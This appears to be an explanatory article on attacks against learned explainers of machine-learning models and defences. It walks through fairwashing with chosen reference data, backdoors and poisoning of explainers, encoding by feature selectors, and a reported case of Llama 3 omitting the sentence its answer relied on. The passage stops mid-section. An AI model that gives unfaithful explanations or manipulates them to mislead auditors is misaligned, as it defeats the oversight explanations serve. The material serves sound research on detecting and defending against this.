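# Attacks on learned explainers of machine-learning models, and defences against them

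## What is a learned explainer, and who might attack it?

When a bank turns down a loan because a machine-learning model scored the application low, the applicant will want reasons. The model supplies only the score, so a second piece of software, an explainer, has to supply the reasons. It takes the model and one input and returns an account of why the model gave its output. Many explainers are themselves models trained on data. These learned explainers make the same kinds of mistake as other trained models and are vulnerable to many of the same tricks. These weaknesses matter because people rely on explanations. Developers use them to find faults, auditors use them to look for bias, and both the EU's data-protection regulation and its AI Act ask for explanations of automated decisions, as Noppel notes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), a doctoral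 thesis on attacks against explanations.

Suppose the bank's model, f, reads four things about each applicant: yearly income in thousands of euros, debt as a percentage of income, years in the present job, and the percentage of past borrowers in the applicant's postcode who defaulted. It combines them like this:

f(x) = 58 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt + 1 × years in job − 3 × postcode default rate

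The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant earns 34, owes 40 per cent, has spent five years in her job and lives in a postcode with a default rate of 8 per cent. She scores 40, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant (income 40, debt 30 per cent, six years in the job, postcode default rate 4 per cent) scores 60. Of the 20-point difference, her postcode accounts for 12 points, her debt for 4, her income for 3 and her time in the job for 1. In a postcode with the average default rate, she would have scored 52 and got the loan. Suppose also that postcode closely tracks ethnicity in this city, so the bank would rather not mention it in a letter.

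Nobody needs an explainer for a model this small, because a simple model is its own best explanation (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). A real credit model might have hundreds of features that interact in ways no one can follow by eye. The small model is useful here because anyone can work out the right answer and compare an explanation with it.

An explainer g takes the explained model f and an input x, and returns g(f, x), an explanation of what f did with x. The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its influence on the prediction. The list "postcode −12, debt −4, income −3, job −1" is an attribution. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the explained model relied on. A letter that gave debt, income and a fairly short time in the job as the reasons, but left out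 postcode, would be badly unfaithful, even though all three did lower the applicant's score. The letter would still sound reasonable, so plausibility is a poor test of faithfulness.

### From gradients to trained explainers

The most basic explainer involves no learning. It computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input, which is the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) writes this as g(f, x) = ∇ₓf(x). For the bank's model, the gradient is the four weights, 0.5, −0.4, 1 and −3. These are the same for every applicant, so they cannot show that this applicant's postcode was unusual. They also depend on the units, so measuring income in euros instead of thousands of euros would make its weight a thousand times smaller. For a neural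 network, the gradient varies between inputs, sometimes sharply between inputs that are very close together. Computing it takes one extra pass through the network and requires access to the network's internals.

LIME needs only the model's answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input with some features blanked out or replaced, sends each copy z to f, and records the answer. It then looks for the simple model h that minimises

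Σ π(z) × (f(z) − h(z))² + Ω(h)

where the sum runs over the altered copies. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so nearby copies count most, and σ sets how near is near. The term Ω(h) penalises complexity; in practice it caps the number of features that h may use. With h linear, its coefficients are the explanation. LIME is therefore a learned explainer in a small way: it fits a handful of parameters to data, uses them once, and starts again for the next applicant.

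Ribeiro and colleagues gave a good example of why people want explainers. Their text classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem the accuracy figure hadn't revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

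LIME's method has two weak points. It is designed only for local faithfulness, which means agreement with f in the neighbourhood of x, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no straight-line surrogate will be faithful if f bends sharply even there. The more serious weakness is that the altered copies often look nothing like real inputs, so, as Noppel points out, LIME queries the model in regions where it had no training data. A bank that could tell LIME's artificial applicants from real ones could give them different answers.

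SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, borrows from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players, and here the players are features and the winnings are the prediction. For a feature i out of n,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are in place, and the first is a weight that makes the result an average over all the orders in which features could arrive. The averaging earns its keep when features interact. Say a model deducts 12 points from anyone who has both high debt and a new job, and nothing for either alone. Whichever of the two arrives second appears to cost 12 points and the other appears to cost nothing. Averaged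 over both orders, each gets −6.

A credit model needs a value for every feature, so it cannot run on the features in S alone. SHAP fills in the missing features with values from reference data, a set of examples against which it compares the input, and averages the model's outputs. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP value is then weight × (applicant's value − average value), which gives the −12, −4, −3 and −1 worked out above for the refused applicant.

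Suppose the bank instead chooses reference data made up of people from postcodes with the same 8 per cent default rate as the applicant's, but who are otherwise average. Their mean score is 48. The applicant is 8 points below it, and SHAP assigns those points to debt, income and job, and none to postcode. Every step of the calculation is correct and f has not changed. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three desirable properties (one is that the scores add up to the prediction), but their proof applies once a way of removing features has been chosen, so it does not protect against a bad choice of reference data.

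SHAP is also slow. Computing exact values requires the model's output on every subset of features, and 60 features have more than a billion billion subsets. KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, samples subsets and solves a weighted regression, again separately for each input.

Amortised explainers spread that cost. They train one network, once, to produce explanations for every input in a single pass. An early example is the masking network that Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, built for image classifiers. Given an image X and a class, such as "beagle", it outputs a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each part of the image, high where the evidence for the class lies. Training minimises

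L(M) = λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − log f(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ f(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

Here f is the classifier's probability for the chosen class, and Φ(X, M) is the image with everything outside the mask replaced by a filler. TV(M) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it penalises ragged masks. AV(M) is the average mask value, so it penalises large masks. The third term is small when the classifier still recognises the beagle from the kept region alone, and the fourth is small when it no longer recognises the beagle without that region. The λs set the balance, and Dabkowski and Gal used 10, 0.001, 5 and 0.3. The exponent of 0.3 keeps the penalty significant even for small probabilities, so a leftover probability of 0.001 still adds about 0.6 to the loss.

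Dabkowski and Gal used a blurred copy of the image as filler half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, to stop the network from exploiting any one filler. When they always supplied the true class, the network learned to ignore it and masked the most prominent object, so they supplied a false class 30 per cent of the time and rewarded an empty mask in those cases. A network trained to explain will take a shortcut if the objective allows it. The worst known shortcut is encoding, in which the choice of features shown carries the prediction, although the features themselves do not support it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) identified it in several amortised explainers.

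Amortisation makes explanations faster to produce. Optimising a mask for one image directly normally takes more than a hundred iterations, while the trained network handles more than a hundred images a second. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) did the same for Shapley values. It trained a network on the regression that KernelSHAP solves, but across all inputs at once, so that training requires no true Shapley values. KernelSHAP took about 454 minutes to explain 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10, and FastSHAP took 0.04. Training FastSHAP had taken 694 minutes, so it saves time overall after roughly 1,530 images. On a second image set, it does so after about 135.

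Learned explainers give up some accuracy for speed. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared an amortised explainer called CoRTX with SHAP on census records with 13 features. CoRTX took 0.00015 seconds per record where SHAP took about one second, but its error was a little over three times as large, which may well be tolerable. The explanation is also less closely tied to the model, because the masking network has no access to the classifier once trained. If a bank retrained f but not such a g, g would go on describing the old model. FastSHAP comes with a proof that a perfectly trained, sufficiently flexible network outputs exact Shapley values, but the proof covers only inputs drawn from the training distribution, and an attacker can use others.

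*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a network pretrained on synthetic tables that estimates attributions for new data without querying the explained model. Its stated aim is to be "true to the data" rather than "true to the model", so it gives up on faithfulness in the sense used here. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead builds attribution into the predicting model, so that one network outputs both the prediction and its attributions.

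Explaining a prediction by giving each feature a score is hard to apply to language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the difficulties, starting with how to define the prediction (a single word, a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct) and what counts as a feature (a word fragment, a sentence or a retrieved document). Two newer kinds of learned explainer work on a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active units that people can try to label. One unit might respond to mentions of debt, another to place names. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and its output is fluent even when the description is wrong.

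### Three kinds of attack on trained models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model go wrong. In images, the change can be too faint to see or confined to a single pixel. The attacker usually finds it by following the model's gradient towards the wrong answer. An attacker targeting an explainer instead tries to change the explanation while keeping the model's output about the same. Baniecki and Biecek write this as replacing x with x′ so that f(x) ≈ f(x′) but g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′), where f is the model and g is the explainer. If g is a network, the attacker can follow its gradient too, and researchers have fooled Dabkowski and Gal's masking network this way.

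Data poisoning happens earlier, before a model is finished. The attacker slips altered examples into the model's training data, and a small percentage can be enough, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of explanation methods in computer security. When the explainer is learned, the attacker can poison the training data of g as well as that of f. Baniecki and Biecek also count tampering with the data that an explainer consults when it runs, as in the reference-data trick above, which changes neither model.

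A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a contractor could train f to approve any application with an income ending in 777. Tests on ordinary applications won't reveal the backdoor, because f handles them normally. Explanations can reveal the trigger, because an accurate attribution tends to highlight it, and defenders have built detectors on that basis. The attacker therefore has a motive to corrupt the explanation too. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) shows that a trigger can change both the prediction and the explanation, in some cases turning the explanation into the exact inverse of the original.

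### Who attacks, and what for

The owner of a system may be the one attacking its explanations, whereas in most of computer security the owner is the one under attack. The victim may be an applicant who receives a letter explaining a decision, or a regulator who reads many such letters.

| Attacker | What they control | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| A person who alters an input, such as an applicant or a loan broker | The entries in one application, within the limits of what passes unnoticed | A different decision, or reasons that send a reviewer looking in the wrong place |
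| The model's owner, here the bank | f, g, the reference data and everything the bank sends out | Freedom to use the postcode while the letters blame debt |
| A supplier of data or of a pretrained explainer | Some of what f or g learns from, or the parameters of g | Hidden behaviour inside a system that somebody else runs and trusts |
| Someone who rewrites the explanation in transit | The message between the bank and its reader, but neither f nor g | False reasons with no need to fool any model, for instance to steer refused applicants towards a paid "credit repair" service |
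| Someone who learns secrets from explanations | Their own queries and what they do with the replies | A working copy of f, or knowledge of whether a particular person's record was in its training data |

Noppel sorts the tampering attackers by what they can reach: the input, the dataset, the model or the entire system. The bank can reach the entire system, so it can write code that overwrites the explanation. It is not strictly stronger than every other attacker, though, because it cannot reach training data held on someone else's premises, as a data supplier can. An attacker who rewrites the explanation in transit needs no knowledge of machine learning. If the bank uses a conventional digital signature to sign the decision and its reasons together, the reader can detect any later change.

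Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker who knows the parameters of f and g can compute gradients directly, while one who sees only outputs has to probe. The outsider may not know which explainer is in use, and *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 150. If the bank uses an amortised explainer downloaded from a public source, some of that uncertainty disappears, because the attacker can download it too and practise on it.

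### What an attack does to the decision and to the reasons

Noppel's scheme classifies attacks by whether they alter, preserve or ignore the prediction, and likewise the explanation. An attack that tampers with the output must alter at least one of the two, which leaves five combinations.

| Prediction | Explanation | Noppel's name | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter | Ignore | Prediction-only | An applicant adjusts the entries on the form until the score reaches 50 and does not care what reasons go on file |
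| Ignore | Alter | Explanation-only | A saboteur wants the reasons in the letters to be nonsense, whichever way the decisions go |
| Alter | Preserve | Explanation-preserving | A broker's trigger turns a refusal into an approval, while the reasons on file look just as they would without the trigger |
| Preserve | Alter | Prediction-preserving | The bank refuses the same people as before, but the letters blame debt instead of the postcode |
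| Alter | Alter | Dual | A doctored application wins approval, and the reasons shown to the reviewer point to a steady job |

The prediction-preserving row includes fairwashing, which means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Fairwashing is hard to catch from the model's decisions alone because it doesn't change them. The table excludes theft of secrets because the thief reads the outputs without altering them.

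An attacker who alters explanations may be targeted, wanting one particular explanation every time, such as "debt too high", or untargeted, accepting anything far from the truth. Noppel describes a semitargeted attack between these two, where the false explanation depends on the true one, as when the bank suppresses the postcode's score and leaves every other score alone. A careful bank would choose this attack, since thousands of identical letters would attract attention. Noppel also argues that an attacker who preserves explanations to stay hidden should imitate those an honestly trained model would have given, including their flaws. Explanations that match an expert's idea of the right reasons too neatly could be a clue to the attack.

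### What a secure pipeline would need

Four properties together would protect against the attackers in the first table. Faithfulness means that the reasons in the letter are the ones f relied on. Robustness means that changes too small to matter to an honest reader cannot substantially change the explanation. Verifiability means that someone who does not trust the bank can check that the explanation came from the stated explainer applied to the model that made the decision. Confidentiality means that the explanation reveals no more about the model or its training data than necessary.

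None of the four guarantees the others. An explainer that attributed every refusal to debt would be perfectly robust but useless. Noppel also finds that definitions of robustness written with different attackers in mind can conflict. For example, it seems sensible to require that an explanation stay the same under small changes to the input, but the broker with the trigger wants the explanation to stay the same while the decision flips.

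Explanations can reveal a model that its owner wants to keep confidential. If the bank explained its refusals with gradients, a single letter would reveal all four weights of f. With SHAP, it would take two letters, sent to applicants who differ on every feature. Dividing the difference between their scores for a feature by the difference between their values gives that feature's weight. Full-scale models have the same problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, observes that hiding a model's parameters does not help much if the service provides gradients. Withholding explanations does not fully solve the problem either, because an attacker can sometimes derive them from the predictions.

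The easy way to let outsiders check the letters is to publish f and the reference data, but a bank will have commercial and privacy reasons to refuse. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the computation. With one, the bank could in principle keep f secret and still show that it ran g as stated. The proof would not show that g was a good explainer for f, or that the bank had picked its reference data fairly.

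## Can a learned explainer mislead when nobody attacks it?

An honest bank could use a trained explainer exactly as its designers intended and still send out letters that give the wrong reasons, because the training objective itself can be at fault. The clearest examples are L2X (Chen et al., 2018) and INVASE (Yoon et al., 2019), two methods that learn to select features.

Each method trains two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and chooses a few features. A predictor sees only those features and has to name the label. After training, the selector serves as the explainer, and its choice of features for an input is the explanation. If a network can get the answer from three features, the thinking goes, those three must hold the evidence. As Jethani and colleagues set it out, both networks maximise the average, over the training data, of

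log p(y | mask(x, S)) − λ R(S)

Here S is the set of features the selector chose for x, mask(x, S) is the input with everything outside S hidden, and p is the probability the predictor gives to the label y. R(S) is a penalty that grows with the number of features shown, and λ sets its weight. INVASE penalizes each extra feature, while L2X sets a fixed limit on how many the selector may show. The label can be the true outcome or, when the aim is to explain f, the output of f.

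### How two networks come to share a code

A masked input reveals both the values of the visible features and which features are visible. The selector receives the full input, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of features. The predictor trains on the same objective, so it learns to decode the label from that choice.

Each image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the selector shows a single pixel, that pixel's position alone can carry up to log₂(784), or about 9.6 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes only log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, so the selector could use a code in which one position means "seven" and another means "two". When Jethani and colleagues limited L2X to one pixel per image, its predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network given whole images.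 Nobody can recognise a digit from one pixel, so the selector must have classified the image itself, and the highlighted pixel doesn't show how it did so.

Jethani and colleagues proved that the objective favours such codes. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the label is a deterministic function of the input, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with every feature shown. It also assumes that hidden features take a marker value found nowhere in the data, so the predictor can always tell which ones are hidden. Under these conditions, the best solution shows at most one feature per input. Because there are at least as many features as classes, each class can have its own feature as a signal. The predictor is then always right, and showing a second feature would add to the penalty without improving the prediction.

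Determinism always holds when y is the decision of a fixed model, because such a model gives the same answer to the same input. The bank's model has four features and two possible decisions. A selector could show income for everyone approved and debt for everyone refused. Its predictor would never make a mistake, and every refusal letter would give debt as the reason, even when debt did not cause the refusal.

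Uncertain labels don't prevent encoding either. A further lemma shows that each pattern of visible features can stand for a different set of class probabilities. With up to two of 784 pixels visible, there are 307,721 patterns, enough to encode finely graded probabilities, such as those for a digit that is probably a four but possibly a nine.

Lemma 2 concerns a subtler omission. Suppose the label comes from a decision tree in which some features only determine which branch to follow, and each branch ends in a rule that uses its own distinct set of features. Jethani and colleagues call the features that determine the branch control-flow features, and they proved that the best solution leaves them out. The predictor can infer the branch from which features are shown, so adding the control-flow features would only raise the penalty.

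Their example is a model that predicts death in patients with chest pain. The model should use cardiac imaging if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if it is normal. The selector shows one scan or the other and never the troponin result, although troponin mattered for every patient. Similarly, a bank's model might first check the postcode, then judge applicants from some areas on debt and the rest on time in the job. The bank's letters would mention debt or time in the job but never the postcode, so the bank would unintentionally hide its use of postcodes.

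### Testing the features instead of the code

An obvious check is to hide everything outside S and see whether a model can still predict the label. The explained model is poorly suited to this because it wasn't trained on masked inputs. ROAR (Hooker and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains a new model on them. But if the masks contain a code, the new model learns it just as the original predictor did. *Don't be fooled* (2023) raises the same objection and adds that retraining takes a lot of computation, because every type of explanation needs its own model.

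EVAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, trains the evaluating model on random masks that give each feature an even chance of being visible, whatever the input. The pattern of visible features therefore carries no information about the label, so the evaluator can only learn from their values. If trained perfectly, it gives the true probability of each label given the visible values. To check how close it gets in practice, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 separate models on artificial data with 11 features, one for every subset of features. EVAL-X's scores were slightly lower than those models' scores but followed the same broad pattern.

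REAL-X is an explainer built on the same idea. Its predictor trains on random masks, and its selector then learns to pick the few features that make this predictor most accurate. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn to decode an arbitrary code in them. Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimiser and penalty but trains the two networks jointly, to check that any gain from REAL-X came from training them separately.

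| Method | Digits: accuracy of its own predictor | Digits: accuracy under EVAL-X | Chest X-rays: radiologists' average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |

L2X's score under EVAL-X is close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. But a middling score does not always mean that the explainer is using a code. INVASE, for example, seemed to optimise badly on images and picked much the same pixels for every digit, so its features may just have been uninformative.

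For the last column, two radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays and ranked the methods by whether the highlighted areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. They ranked REAL-X first almost every time. This is evidence that its highlights are medically plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. The EVAL-X column also favors REAL-X somewhat, because REAL-X trains on nearly the same quantity that EVAL-X measures.

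The artificial data provide a cleaner test because the right answer is known. In three datasets, the sign of one feature, the control-flow feature, determined which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected this feature for every input, L2X for 24 to 62 per cent of inputs and INVASE for 38 to 47 per cent. Lemma 2 implies that L2X and INVASE would never select it at a perfect optimum. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to the fact that L2X's training does not discourage including a feature when its limit on the number selected leaves room. But on one dataset 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, against 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

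### A definition of encoding, and a problem for REAL-X

Encoding was described only through examples until *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defined it. Suppose an explanation shows the features v with values a, and let E be 1 if the explainer chose v for this input and 0 otherwise. The explainer encodes if, for some set of explanations that it produces with positive probability, the label y and E are dependent given that the features v have the values a. Someone who already knows these values then learns more about the label from the explainer's choice to show them.

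One of Puli and colleagues' examples uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label matches a with probability 0.9 and is the opposite otherwise. If c is 0, the label follows b in the same way. The explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, because a is irrelevant half the time. Someone who also knows that the explainer selected a can infer that c is 1, and should raise the probability to 0.9. The explainer therefore encodes, even though it always shows a relevant coin. An explainer that always shows the same feature can't encode, even if that feature is useless, because its selection carries no information about the input.

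Puli and colleagues asked which scores can detect encoding. They call a score a weak detector if its top-scoring explanations never encode, and a strong detector if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does. ROAR and a related test called FRESH are neither. As Puli and colleagues describe them, both tests hide or remove the chosen features and give the top score if the remaining features don't predict the label. In the coin example, c alone doesn't predict the label once the relevant coin is removed, so the encoding explainer gets the top score.

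EVAL-X is only a weak detector. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus a multiple of the information that the choice adds about the label once the values are known. The table gives both scores for the coins, using natural logarithms and the multiple of 20 from their experiments. Higher scores are better.

| What the explainer shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
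|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that c points to | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that c points to | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X scores the complete explanation highest, as a weak detector should. But explanations usually have a length limit, and if the limit here is one coin, the complete explanation is too long and the encoding one scores highest among those that remain. REAL-X trains its selector to maximise essentially this score. Puli and colleagues tested it on pictures made of four patches, where a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs supplied the label. When limited to showing one patch, REAL-X chose the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image in the dataset. Its perfect record with control-flow features in 2021 came from tests in which it could show as many features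 as it needed. Limiting explanations to the top one or two reasons, as a refusal letter might, removes that protection.

Someone can also game EVAL-X deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of text classifiers that contain only words that tend to accompany the label being signalled, chosen without reference to how the classifier works. EVAL-X did not flag these explanations when they showed 10 to 100 word fragments. For example, a film review might mention a terrible day and a film that was "not great". An explainer that has already classified the review as negative can show "terrible", which sounds more negative than "not great" but has nothing to do with the film.

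No single setting of STRIPE-X catches every code. For any pair of explainers, one encoding and one not, a large enough multiple of the penalty ranks them correctly, but the multiple needed can grow without limit as the code gets fainter. The score also relies on trained networks to estimate the information in the choice, and those estimates can be wrong.

Puli and colleagues then tested a language model, Llama 3, as an explainer. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film, followed by a sentence that either confirmed the adjectives or said to swap them. They prompted it to judge the sentiment about the film and list the words that mattered, including every word it had based the selection on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it listed the correct adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was correct. Its STRIPE-X score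 was −2.78, whereas an explanation free of encoding can't score below −0.69 on this task. Llama 3 was not trained jointly with a predictor, so the omission of control-flow features is not limited to L2X and similar methods.

### Training against a deceitful selector

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) keeps the joint training and adds an opponent. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a protocol in complexity theory, in which a verifier, Arthur, checks evidence from a powerful but untrusted prover, Merlin. Here Arthur is a classifier that sees only part of each input, such as a group of pixels, and outputs either a class or "don't know". Merlin is a selector trained to help Arthur find the right class. Morgana, the opponent, is a second selector trained to make Arthur output the wrong class. Arthur cannot tell which selector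 picked the part it sees.

Suppose the task is to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code in which sea means boat and sky means island. Morgana can then fool Arthur by showing him the sky from a boat photograph. Training penalises Arthur for the mistake, so he learns to answer "don't know" when shown only sea or sky, and Merlin has to show the boat.

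The guarantee concerns precision: the probability that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the highest rate, in either class, at which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features, and ε_s the highest rate at which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong one. Then the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

1 − ε_c − (κ/r) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/r) ε_s / B)

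B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and r measures how often Morgana succeeds compared with Merlin on inputs where a feature Merlin uses is available. If both error rates are 5 per cent and κ, r and B are all 1, precision is at least 90 per cent. An auditor can measure the error rates on test data without modelling how the data arise.

The remaining quantity, κ, is harder to determine. It is large when a group of features is spread thinly over many inputs of one class and packed into a few inputs of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues give a toy example. One class has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of six fish. The other class has six pictures that each show a single fish, and one picture of all six fruits. Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. Any particular fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only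 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Yet Morgana can exploit the code only in the two pictures with six objects. In this example κ is 6, which, with 5 per cent error rates, would lower the guaranteed precision from 90 to 71 per cent.

Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently confirm that a real dataset has a small κ. They assume that κ and r stay moderate. On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision stayed above the bound, which was tight for large masks and loose for small ones. The theory covers only problems with two classes, where each input has a definite right answer.

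Wäldchen and colleagues tested Morgana's effect using census records. They trained the system to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature, and penalised Merlin for showing sex. When Morgana had no influence on Arthur, Merlin signalled the answer by showing education for men and working hours for women. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90 per cent of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide sex again, but accuracy then fell to 45 per cent, so the discrimination stopped as well. They had removed marital status and relationship from the records before the test, because both closely track sex and Merlin could have used them as honest-looking substitutes. In a bank's records, postcode could similarly substitute for ethnicity.

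Arthur is a purpose-built classifier, so a bank would have to replace f with Arthur to get the benefit. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could then test Arthur with their own Morgana. The result would depend on that Morgana being about as capable as the bank's Merlin.

### Masks that exploit the classifier

The masking network of Dabkowski and Gal avoids a shared code in another way, by training against a finished classifier that cannot adapt to it. But Phang, Park and Geras (2020) point out in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* that a mask can act as an adversarial example. It can score well on its objective by disrupting the classifier, without marking anything a person would recognise as evidence.

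Zolna and colleagues had proposed a remedy earlier in 2020. They kept training the classifier on masked images, saved its past versions in a pool, and trained the masking network against classifiers drawn from that pool. A trick that works on one version is then less likely to succeed. Phang and colleagues compared this method with training against a fixed classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and scored how well the masks matched boxes that people had drawn around the objects. With an objective like Dabkowski and Gal's, masks trained against a fixed classifier covered about 12 per cent of the image on average and scored 23.6 out of 100. Masks trained against the changing pool covered 52 per cent and scored 64.7, only about five points above the 59.8 for marking the entire image. When the objective instead rewarded uncertainty outside the mask, the scores were closer, at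 53.7 with the fixed classifier and 63.0 with the pool.

However, an explanation that matches an object's bounding box more closely is not necessarily more faithful, because the classifier may have relied on the background. Phang and colleagues state that a network trained against a changing pool of classifiers learns to find regions that any classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a particular one. A bank that had to explain its own classifier f would therefore have to use the version trained against a fixed classifier, despite its blind spots.

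### Accurate on average, wrong for some

Amortised explainers such as FastSHAP are less likely to go wrong in these ways, because they have a definite target, the Shapley values that a slow calculation would give. They typically fail through ordinary prediction error, which is larger for some inputs than for others, so an explainer with a low average error can still give an individual applicant a wrong explanation. Chuang and colleagues attribute this error to the networks learning the general distribution of explanations instead of concentrating on one input.

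*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) includes a pizza review that a language model had classified as negative. The slow method highlighted "not amazing". The amortised explainer missed that phrase and highlighted "Better than", from a sentence praising the pizza, and its output gave no sign that this explanation was worse than the others.

Their remedy is to predict which explanations will be poor and spend more computing time on those. They offer two warning scores. One comes from training the amortised explainer several times from different random starting points (20 in their experiments) and measuring how much the resulting networks disagree about an input. The other comes from a separate network trained to predict the explainer's error. The user decides what share of inputs may keep the fast explanation, and every input whose warning score is too high gets

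λ × (fast explanation) + (1 − λ) × (sampled explanation)

The sampled explanation is a rough estimate of the Shapley values from a limited number of queries to the model. The method groups inputs by warning score and fits a separate mixing weight λ to each group, so it relies more on the fast explanation where that has proved reliable. On two of four datasets, the sampled explanations were worse on average than the fast ones, so replacing the fast explanations with them raised the error, while mixing the two lowered it.

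The warning scores picked out the bad cases well. On census records, the mean squared error of the fast explanations was 0.014 overall but under 0.003 for the half with the lowest warning scores. The other half must have averaged about 0.025, roughly eight times as much. On a dataset of toxic and harmless text, the error was 0.032 overall and 0.007 for the half with the lowest scores, a similar ratio. The fallback also improved the worst explanations. When a fifth of the restaurant reviews got the mixture, the worst 4 per cent of explanations matched the slow method's ranking of words better than the worst 10 per cent had with the fast explainer alone.

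All of these errors measure distance from the Shapley values, so if a bank had picked its reference data to hide the postcode's influence, the error would be low even though the letter was misleading. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also fitted and tested the warning scores on ordinary data. Disagreement among 20 networks is a sensible way to flag inputs that happen to be difficult, but it misses cases where all 20 make the same mistake, and an attacker who can choose the input could search for such a case.

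## How can a small change to the input falsify an explanation?

The model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) outputs the larger of its two inputs. At the point (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00. A slight rise in x₁ raises the output and a slight rise in x₂ doesn't change it, so the gradient is (1, 0) and x₁ gets all the credit. Changing each input by 0.01 can move the point to (0.99, 1.00), where the gradient is (0, 1) and x₂ gets all the credit. The output is still 1.00, so someone watching only the output wouldn't notice the change.

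How much the explanation changes depends on the explainer. With zero as the reference for both inputs, Shapley values give x₁ a score of 0.505 and x₂ a score of 0.495 at the first point, and the reverse at the second, so each score changes by only 0.01. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the real one, gives all the credit to x₁ at the first point and all of it to x₂ at the second. This is because x₁ is the larger input all along the line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), and x₂ is the larger all along the line to the second point.

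Neural networks contain many such kinks. They often use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The function max(x₁, x₂) can be written with one such unit, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is piecewise constant. The gradient stays the same within one region of inputs and jumps at the border with the next.

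### Searching for the change

According to Baniecki and Biecek, the first attack on explanations came from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. With δ for the change to the input, the attacker's problem is to

maximise D(g(f, x), g(f, x + δ))

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and f predicting the same class for x + δ as for x

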